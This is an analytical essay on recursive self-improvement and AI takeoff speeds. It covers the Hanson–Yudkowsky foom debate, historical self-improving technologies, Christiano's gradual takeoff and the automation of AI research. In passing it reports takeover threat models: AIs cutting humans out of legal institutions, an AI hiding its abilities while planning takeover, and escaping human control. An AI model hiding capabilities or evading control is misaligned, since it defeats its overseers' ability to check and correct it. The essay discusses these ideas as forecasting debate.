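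Hanson later compared minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, and nobody understands very deeply why it works so well. Someone with a complete theory of cities could, in principle, build a better New York on cheap land and make trillions of dollars. Hanson said nobody worries about this because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting lots of details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

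Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know nothing about the real world. He argued that a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" wouldn't know that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things, which a stock of facts couldn't replace. Hanson replied that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with nonsense, so this was a bad test of the knowledge that conversation needs.

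Hanson then asked how many big insights a foom would take. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold. He thought this was far from enough, and he wanted evidence that so many powerful insights lay close together.

Yudkowsky pointed to the flaws of the human brain. Neurons run less than a millionth as fast as transistors, and scientists spend much of their mental effort on false leads and silly ideas. He thought fixing such flaws could make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that people can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

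I think Hanson gets the better of this exchange. The brain's flaws are good evidence that much better minds are possible, but weak evidence about how hard those minds are to design, or whether the improvements would come from a few big ideas or thousands of small ones. Yudkowsky said he had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out why he held his view on this. A few days later he listed the claim that intelligence is mostly about architecture among positions he was stating without justification.

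Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would get its knowledge. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, but he said an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knew. Large language models inherit that knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, without anyone entering the facts by hand. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a person.

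### Would the gains leak?

Hanson thought humans had gained a huge lead over chimpanzees because our innovations were hard for chimpanzees to copy. Companies copy each other much more easily, and he expected AI projects to do so too.

Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008) that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, and each formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages, even if they had started with the same source code. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different architectures. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 could get standard sets of examples, but didn't buy ready-made thoughts to plug into their programs. He thought an AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement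 to a differently built AI.

He also doubted that AIs would specialise and trade with one another. Doing biology research as well as a person takes general abilities that are useful for many other jobs, so he thought an AI with human-like skill in only one job was as unlikely as a global economy that could make toasters but no other appliances. And he thought AIs that understood algorithms well enough to swap improvements could already do AI theory, so the takeoff would start before the trading did.

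Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins* (2008), that the designs Yudkowsky had in mind came from visionaries, who always take incompatible approaches, while commercial software developers try much harder to follow standards and share code. New technologies tend to start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail, and then settle on common standards. People who stick with odd designs then tend to lose to groups that can share improvements. Yudkowsky's argument about timing also has a gap, because human programmers can move a better algorithm from one system to another long before either system understands it.

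Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared everything with each other, people couldn't install the improvements in their own brains. He thought that AIs that didn't care about us would easily agree to cut us out of the legal system, and would gain a lot by doing so. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. So to show that people were safe, Hanson had to be right about institutions as well as locality, and most of his experience of institutions came from a world in which people ran them.

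### Brain emulation

In 2008, Hanson thought whole-brain emulation, a copy of a particular person's brain that runs as software, was about two to six decades away, and that hand-coded AI would probably take longer. That forecast hasn't held up well, since AI software is now far ahead of emulation. But *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) is still his most detailed account of how a race to build thinking machines might go.

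Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build a brain emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. The first emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative would attract so much money that he doubted the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. The leader would then cut the cost of its emulations by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find. Its owners might earn trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he didn't expect anyone to take over the world.

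Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought that the emulations could turn a small lead into a huge one by working on emulation themselves. Let *s* be the total amount of research done so far, *h* the amount of computer hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*

So research accumulates faster when there are more emulated researchers. As *s* grows, the software gets more efficient, so *e* grows too. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, then *s* doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times as fast. A project whose research doubled every year could then double it about every five weeks. Shulman thought a government might provide the hardware by giving the project a large share of the country's computers.

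Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that the leader could spend its profits on research, but anyone else with money could fund research too, and that being good at making emulations doesn't necessarily make you better at finding cheaper ways to make them. This is a good answer if the leader sells its emulations, because rivals can then put them to work on research too, but it is weaker against Shulman's government project, which could keep them all for itself.

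Shulman also suggested that the leader could copy a few carefully chosen, loyal people millions of times, and that these copies would work together better than any group in history. Hanson doubted this because twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Yudkowsky saw emulations as just people running on different hardware, so he thought they would not be recursive in the way a seed AI would. But he also thought that anyone who could make them a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would know enough to make them smarter. He joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and said that most fooms might therefore be slow, so anyone who expected a particular one to be fast needed to argue for it.

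### Later rounds

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The argument continued in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if one AI project pulled far ahead of the rest. Hanson responded that year on his blog, Overcoming Bias, with a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*.

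Hanson describes intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. Brains and software do these tasks by combining modules, parts that each do a particular job. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that is much better at all of them needs thousands of better modules. He thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

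Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square while everyone bows down. But industry took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places, and Hanson thought superintelligence would be similar. Three years later, in another Overcoming Bias post, he described the typical foom story as a small team finding a single big innovation in architecture.

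In the 2014 post, Hanson accepted that better software might help people write better software, but argued that this would help everyone. If outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project that made the improvements, the project gains little on the rest of the world. It could keep its improvements secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for further work.

This is Hanson's best point, because recursive self-improvement could make AI progress extremely fast without giving one project a large lead. To gain such a lead, a project must have something that the others can't buy, copy or discover soon enough. Hanson did think a sudden jump was plausible for brain emulations, since an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

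Hanson was less convincing about how long software would take to match us. He wrote that it might do so "in centuries", largely because people were so bad at writing software that could compete with the modules in our brains. That estimate now looks far too slow, but his argument that a small project can't outpace the rest of the world doesn't depend on when AI becomes capable.

### What each side gave up

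Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky adopted the other's view, but both made some concessions. Hanson said in 2008 that he approved of Yudkowsky working on how to make a very powerful AI safe, even though he thought the scenario was unlikely. He worried that too many people would overestimate its chances and neglect other important problems.

Yudkowsky said that his core argument did not require a foom to take a week, and would still work if it took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Allowing for a slower foom is an important concession, because the project would have to stay secret for longer. Hardly anyone would have time to copy or stop the AI if the foom took hours, but over several years the project would have to keep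 out spies, competitors and governments.

They also never agreed on how to reason about something with no close precedent. Yudkowsky pointed out that a processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He thought this gap was small compared with the whole range of possible timescales, so a foom would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He called this version of the argument "pretty naive" but thought it showed that our ideas of fast and slow were just human habits. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

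I share his suspicion. People build the computers, run the experiments and pay the bills, so human timescales matter as long as the AI depends on people.

Yudkowsky also asked why Hanson's model of an economy with intelligent machines was any better tested than his own model of chip engineers who run on their own chips. Nobody had observed either situation. Hanson said that specialists in economic growth were best placed to judge, but Yudkowsky replied that all their experience was with humans. Both men believed that two rational people who trusted each other's reasoning should not keep disagreeing, so it was rather embarrassing that they still did.

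Evidence about AI could not easily settle that dispute, but it could help settle others. Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that he did not expect, given his analysis. One was that programmers would smoothly improve an AI from roughly human level to the level of a very smart human, and then a little beyond, without setting off an intelligence explosion. Another was that a large population of specialised AIs would trade their skills and improve together while people shared in the benefits. He thought Hanson considered this second outcome the most likely one for AI.

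## Have earlier technologies improved themselves too?

Several earlier technologies have helped to improve themselves, but people always did an essential part of the work. Lathes make parts for better lathes, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Step 4 of the distinguishing claim, that no earlier technology improved itself without people doing some of the thinking, is therefore correct. How much this matters depends on what thinking they did and how much faster the improvement would be without them.

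### Four loops with people in them

A screw-cutting lathe contains a screw that moves the cutting tool at a steady rate. Any error in that screw carries over to every screw the lathe cuts. The English engineer Henry Maudslay, who built these lathes around 1800, took great care to make accurate screws, because a better screw made a better lathe, which could cut better screws. In the 1770s, John Wilkinson's boring mill impressed steam-engine builders by making a fifty-inch cylinder that was true to within the thickness of an old shilling. By the 1850s, Joseph Whitworth, who had once worked for Maudslay, had a machine that could measure to a millionth of an inch.

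That took about eighty years, and the extra accuracy came from people, because a lathe reproduces its own errors in the parts it makes and adds new ones. In Whitworth's method of making flat surfaces, for example, workers compared three metal plates in pairs and scraped off the high spots until all three fitted one another. Two plates can fit perfectly if one is hollow and the other bulges, but three plates that all fit one another must be flat. Because someone had thought of this test, workers could make plates flatter than any tool in the workshop.

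Compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run, have a much faster loop. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version can compile the next. The standard way to build GCC, a widely used free compiler, is to build it three times. The old compiler first builds the new one. The new one then builds itself, so it benefits from its own optimisations. Finally, the result builds itself again, and if this third version differs from the second, something has gone wrong.

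When an optimising compiler compiles itself, each round takes minutes or hours and needs no human help, but the improvement stops after the second round. Yudkowsky (in Hanson and Yudkowsky) explains that an optimising compiler should make a program do the same thing faster, so compiling itself doesn't make it any better at finding optimisations. Compilers keep improving because programmers keep thinking of new things for them to do.

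Chip design depends more heavily on earlier chips. In 1971, engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor by hand, with about 2,300 transistors. Large processors now have tens of billions, which software running on earlier chips places and connects. A new generation has typically taken about two years. People still decide what the chip is for, handle what the software can't, and build the factories.

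For decades, the time it took to double the number of transistors on a chip stayed roughly the same, although software was taking over more and more of the design. Using computers to design better chips may have been essential to maintaining this pace, even if it didn't increase it. Yudkowsky guessed that ten-year-old computers would barely slow Intel's engineers down. He had a point about speed, but his guess seems wrong if it means the engineers could manage without modern computers.

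Science is the closest precedent for AI research, since it can produce better ways of finding things out. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders inbred corn for several generations and then crossed the inbred lines. A hybrid that did well in Iowa might do badly in Alabama, so the breakthrough was a procedure for breeding the right corn for each place. But the corn didn't improve the procedure, and every round needed breeders and years of planting.

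Other research did improve how research is done. The statistician R. A. Fisher worked out much of the modern theory of experiments at an agricultural station in the 1920s, and plant breeders then used it to compare new varieties. This cycle has no obvious end, but each round takes years or decades, and until recently every important step depended on human thought. In 2008, Yudkowsky did not think that computers had yet improved human thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

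### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 debate with loops like these. Tools often help people improve other tools, which sometimes help improve the first ones. If the loop is short and the help is substantial, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these "storms" of mutual improvement usually died down soon, and that no more than three in human history had done much to change how fast the world economy grew.

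Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that has found tools unusually good at improving one another and plans to spend millions pushing them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but will keep the main improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention on the scale of animal or human brains. He added that he would be suspicious if it talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would hardly talk that way.

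Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a proposal to use computers to help people think about complicated problems. He wanted to start with computer programmers, who could use the new tools to build the next ones. *Key Quotes*, an online selection of his writing, includes his complaint that most people could imagine only a "one-pass improvement". He hoped better ways to handle symbols on a screen would help people form better concepts, which would help them devise even more powerful ways to handle symbols.

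Engelbart's team built its system and worked with it every day. In 1968 he demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, including hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson thought Engelbart's laboratory should have been an ideal case for an UberTool. Engelbart had understood, years before almost anyone else, what computer tools would look like and how they could improve one another. Yet the tools didn't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Hanson asked why anyone should fear that a small team of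 AIs would take over the world when nobody had needed to fear that Engelbart's laboratory would.

Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the example more seriously after reading some of Engelbart's 1962 proposal, but he thought the loop had been too weak because Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of thinking and didn't change the brain's algorithms. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Yudkowsky said the case would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

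The laboratory also got nearly all its progress from outside. Engelbart needed other companies' chips and electricity, and his tools could do little to improve either. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, making it 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. A company in that position might as well sell its tools to everyone.

Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that an office worker with a modern computer was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, because a productivity gain contributes to self-improvement only if people can use it to make better tools. The distinction is useful, but nobody had measured this kind of gain in Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky made up the percentages for illustration. He admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper, and he was also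 explaining a failure he already knew about.

It's also possible that Engelbart's idea never got a proper trial. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998), an account of his Turing Award lecture, observes that everyday computing closely resembled the 1960s demonstrations but had badly missed his main goals. In an introduction to Engelbart and Ruilifson's *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999), Paul Saffo said that the industry still had not worked out how to use ideas that were thirty years old. People adopted the mouse but not the plan to keep improving the people who made such things. This makes the story a poorer test of what a self-improving team could achieve. But it also supports Hanson's view, because losing funding and failing to interest other people are ordinary ways for such a project to end.

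### Why the last human step could matter most

Yudkowsky's reply implies that things would be different if people no longer had to do the remaining work. Simple arithmetic shows why. If a machine makes a share *f* of a project's work instant, the rest takes 1 − *f* of the original time, so the project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Computer engineers use a more general version of this formula, called Amdahl's law.

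| Share of the work that becomes instant | Hours left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and any work AI takes over takes almost no time. Automating the first 50% of the work saves 50 hours but only doubles the project's speed. Going from 90% to 99% saves another nine hours and makes the project ten times faster than it was at 90%. So AI could take over much of AI research and still look like a very good tool, as chip-design software does, because people would still do the rest at their usual pace.

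But the formula exaggerates the gain from automating the last of the work, because it treats automated work as instant. If AI does its share twenty times as fast as people do, automating 90% of the work makes the project about 7 times as fast, automating 99% makes it about 17 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 20 times as fast.

The difference appears in the next round. If the project produces an AI that works forty times as fast as people, the fully automated project doubles its speed, from 20 to 40. The project that is 90% automated goes only from about 7 to about 8, because its researchers still take ten hours over their part. A gain in AI feeds fully into the next gain only when nothing else in the loop is holding it up. (People are not the only thing that could, since experiments also need chips and time.)

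The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. In the 1950s people called early compilers "automatic programming" because the compilers took over the tedious job of writing machine instructions. By that standard, machines automated most of programming long ago, but programmers then wrote much larger programs, which gave them plenty of new work. The same could happen in AI research if people keep finding useful things to do that AI can't. The precedent would not apply if AI could learn the new tasks as quickly as people invented them, which no compiler could do.

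### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Whether people are still in the loop depends partly on what you count as part of the loop. Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem with self-replicating machines. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need somebody to supply one expensive chip. He thought countries racing to build such machines might get there gradually, rather than one country suddenly achieving self-replication while the others had nothing.

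He also imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't have used it to take over the world, because making more computers like it would have required a whole industry of chip factories. A future machine that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of itself, might be enough to do so if it came with a library of designs. He expected races to become less stable as technologies handled more of their own supply chains, because whoever had a small lead could then extend it without waiting for anyone else.

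AI companies have taken over only part of the process that improves their technology. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. The company, which makes the Claude models, says it is handing a growing share of that work to AI but is "not there yet". It also relies on other firms for hardware. Willison (2026) quotes its co-founder Tom Brown as saying that it trains and runs Claude on all four major families of chips, which come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Other companies are trying to use AI to design chips. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* mentions a start-up called Ricursive, which raised $300 million in 2026 to make AI tools for designing AI chips, though even if the tools work, the chips will still have to be manufactured.

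If the "self" is only the model, it is not yet improving itself in Anthropic's sense. If the "self" is the whole company, including its staff, it certainly is improving itself, but so was Engelbart's laboratory. If it also includes chipmakers, universities and customers, this is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's view that the system improving itself is civilisation as a whole. Defining the "self" more broadly makes it easier to say that self-improvement is happening, but harder to say what is new about it.

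In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is by looking at judgement. An improvement loop needs a signal of what counts as better, and something that can change that signal when it stops being useful. He compares many copies of one model, left to themselves, to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they didn't switch approaches when one had clearly failed.

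This also helps to identify the human step in the older loops. Workers could make flatter plates because Whitworth had a good test for flatness, and a compiler can't decide to look for a new kind of optimisation. If people supply the judgement in AI research, they are part of the "self" even when AI writes all the code. But the microphone comparison is weaker as a forecast. A microphone in front of its own speaker picks up nothing new, whereas an AI that runs experiments gets new information, which can show that it was wrong. The agents' failure shows that they lacked good research judgement, but it doesn't show that later agents will lack it. Salvaggio himself says that automating the necessary variety is not impossible.

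### Kind or degree?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) think it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. Simulation, theorem-proving software and computer-aided design all helped to develop new technology before today's general-purpose models existed. They find these models distinctive because one general system can combine so many abilities and apply them to so many tasks. They also point out that after an improvement is proposed, someone or something must test it, put it to use and find that it helps with later work.

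As long as people do some of the essential work, the difference between AI and earlier technologies seems to be one of degree. AI can take on more of the steps than a compiler can, but the speed-up rises smoothly with the share of work it does, and work in a laboratory that is 90% automated still has to wait for people to do their part. Yudkowsky's judgment that Engelbart was "not recursive enough" also suggests that recursion comes in degrees. Hanson noticed this and asked how anyone could have too little of something that Yudkowsky had defined as either present or absent. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's improvements had not sped up his engineering enough to lead to many more improvements. That is a sensible answer, but it makes recursion a matter of how much each improvement contributes to the next.

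Fully automating AI research would be different in kind from what earlier technologies did. A lathe could never have taken over Maudslay's job of working out what was wrong with the lathe, but an AI might do that for AI. If it could also do everything else that researchers do, the loop would no longer depend on how fast people think or how many of them the field can train. Adding chips would add researchers, who would become more capable as AI improved. Earlier technologies offered nothing like that, so we can learn little from their history about how fast such a loop would run. Even a fully automated loop might not lead to runaway improvement, since GCC can already rebuild itself without any help and its third version is the same as its second.

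## How was the claim restated for deep learning?

The claim used to be about a program that rewrites its own source code, but it is now mostly about AI laboratories. In the current version, AI systems take over more and more of the work of building AI, which speeds up research and produces better systems that take over still more of the work. This version became standard after deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, turned out to be the way to build capable AI.

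### Why source code was the wrong place to look

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors. The training program is short by comparison. A language model that read it would learn how it was trained, but almost nothing about how it translates French.

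Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite its own memory routine. A neural network has no separate routine like that to replace, and researchers understand only a little of what its weights do. Such an AI can still help improve AI, but mainly by helping to train another network, which takes a lot of chips and often several months.

Code is also only part of what makes a new system better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes using more computing power and data from improving "software", which it defines broadly to include the network's structure, the training method, ways of getting better data, and the tools people build around a finished model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, yet it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code.

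Software gains have been large too. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the doubling time could be from five to fourteen months. Anthropic describes most of this progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart.

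### What did AlphaGo Zero show?

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. At each turn it searched ahead for a better move than its neural network would have picked alone, and then trained the network to pick moves like that one. The next search therefore started from a stronger network. After three days of training, the program played better than any human.

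In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program got better when DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected such knowledge to stop a clever new design from racing ahead. One laboratory had built the program, and others could not easily copy it without Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise, whereas Hanson had expected AI projects to depend on parts from many companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

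Hanson replied that he had been asking whether one system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but he saw no reason to think it was the last such tool anyone would need. Most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and he expected broadly capable AI to do the same. After earlier Go results, he had argued on Overcoming Bias that big advances are rare and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones.

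Go was a poor test of this disagreement because its rules never change and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times, which isn't possible when running a business or a biology laboratory. Large language models were a better test because they are broad, and the result was mixed. One fairly simple design learned to do thousands of tasks, which counts against Hanson's view that breadth needs thousands of specially built modules. But several companies soon had similar models, as he would have expected.

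AlphaGo Zero also complicated the claim that recursive self-improvement sets AI apart. DeepMind's researchers had designed the training loop, and the program never changed it. Yudkowsky himself concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get something that looks like foom. If he is right, AI might progress surprisingly fast even without recursive self-improvement.

### Ngo and the argument that came too late

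Yudkowsky went further in September 2021, in a conversation published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought events had gone beyond even his own side of the debate with Hanson. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still start to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling AI to somewhat above human level without any recursive self-improvement. This made it more plausible to him that AI would stay at such a level for a while before a foom began. In 2008 he had listed something very like this among the outcomes he did not expect.

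Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, challenged Yudkowsky on this the same month. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, and that abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He argued that if somebody had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to understanding it.

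Yudkowsky answered that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Training a network on ten thousand chips, he said, was another way to get powerful AI, and it happened first. He had always meant recursive self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would get there. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would foom if people lost control of it. Ngo replied that anyone making an argument about the future also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

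Ngo's criticism is fair but limited. Deep learning showed that Yudkowsky could be confident but wrong about both the route to an AI that is good at AI research and what would happen along the way. It did not refute the idea that such an AI could speed up AI research.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential account of what might happen before any explosion in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected AI to have gradually transformed the world by then. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be much faster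 than anything in economic history. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and that the worse version is still quite useful. He therefore expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre AI would already speed up research a little, which would help produce better AI. Progress would accelerate, but without a sudden jump when the AI could do everything itself.

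Yudkowsky replied with his nuclear comparison and said that the mediocre AI might appear only a month, or even an hour, before the great one. He doubted that early AI would show up in economic growth, because governments could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years and an AI planning to take over would have good reason to hide its abilities. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

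Yudkowsky also returned to his example of chimpanzees, which have nearly all our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so small changes could make a huge difference once they happened to help. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, are constantly trying to make their systems more useful and would probably not miss such easy gains.

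Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, mostly sided with Christiano. He thought the nuclear comparison was confusing because AI research has no obvious equivalent of a lost neutron. A researcher who finds nothing this year can keep looking next year. The important factor is how long each breakthrough takes to find compared with the one before. He also noted that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so some levels of ability must be enough for most of a research job but not all of it.

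Christiano has been right so far about this middle stage. Programmers were already using OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in 2021, and five years later AI was doing much more of the work in AI laboratories but still not all of it, so the stage has lasted far longer than a month. His economic prediction remains untested because world output is not yet growing nearly fast enough. Gradual progress up to now also doesn't guarantee that the final stage will be gradual. A language model's ability to predict text may improve smoothly for years, but nobody can tell from that curve when the model will be able to design a superweapon.

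Continuous progress can also be fast. In a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the last.

### The loop through the laboratory

Christiano's mediocre self-improver is close to what people now call AI research automation. The restated claim describes how it could grow into an intelligence explosion:

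1. AI systems take over some of a laboratory's tasks, such as writing code, fixing faults in training runs and carrying out experiments.
2. The laboratory gets through more research each month.
3. The research leads to better training methods, data and tools, and the laboratory uses them to build a better AI system.
4. The new system takes over more tasks, perhaps including the choice of which experiments to run.
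5. The cycle repeats until AI can do all the research, after which the laboratory can add researchers by running more copies.

The fifth step could bring a large increase in research labour all at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a model can also run a great many copies. Forethought expects that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, automated researchers could outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

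Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop its first model, and each model cuts the time needed for a given amount of research by a quarter. If every new model requires the same amount of research, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and even an endless series would be finished within four years of the start. But if each model requires a third more research than the last, the two effects cancel out and every model takes twelve months. The steps can therefore all be true without leading to an explosion.

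Anthropic's description of progress makes the loop more plausible, because if most advances come from large numbers of small experiments, AI can contribute a great deal without brilliant ideas. Hanson had used almost the same premise to argue against foom, since he thought that no small team could produce so many small improvements. But a company running a million copies of a capable AI would have far more workers than the small team he had in mind. Anthropic concedes, however, that people still do most of the work of deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach, and that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce that judgement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a workshop in July 2025 disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go.

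### When does it count as recursive self-improvement?

Institutions now tend to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end of this process. Anthropic's June 2026 definition requires an AI that can build its successor by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, which needs no human intervention.

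These definitions are close, but Anthropic's is about what a system can do, while the institute's is about how the whole process runs. If a company had an AI that could build its successor alone, but its staff still chose the research goals and approved every training run, the company would have recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition but arguably not by the institute's. Neither definition includes speed, so a fully automated laboratory would qualify even if each new model took longer to build than the last.

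Both are much stricter than Ord's usage, which covers AI that helps people improve AI. Under either, a company can truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has not started, even though AI writes most of its code. The stricter usage avoids making every coding assistant sound like the start of an intelligence explosion, but it can draw attention away from what happens before full automation. The AI Security Institute warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure what AI can do and test safeguards, and that each generation of AI will shape the next one more as it does more of the work. Both problems can arise while people are still involved. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards, and this seems more useful than looking for a single line.

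### Software, chip design and chip production

A laboratory that automates all its own research still has to get chips from somewhere. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Who would probably gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a leading model | Owners of AI algorithms and chips, probably in the US |
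| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to produce enough new chips | Also chip firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | Runs robots that build factories and make more chips | Years to build a factory | A wider range of industrial countries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

They expect AI to automate software research first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can train AI on records of how their own staff do it. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new manufacturing method takes physical experiments. Building factories also requires advanced robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

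The software loop might be strong enough to cause a software intelligence explosion by itself. If better algorithms were enough, the explosion would not require new chip factories, which sceptics often point out take years to build. Many proposals for governing AI also rely on tracking chips or the computing power behind each training run. Regulators would learn less and less from these measures if developers kept building much more capable systems with the same chips.

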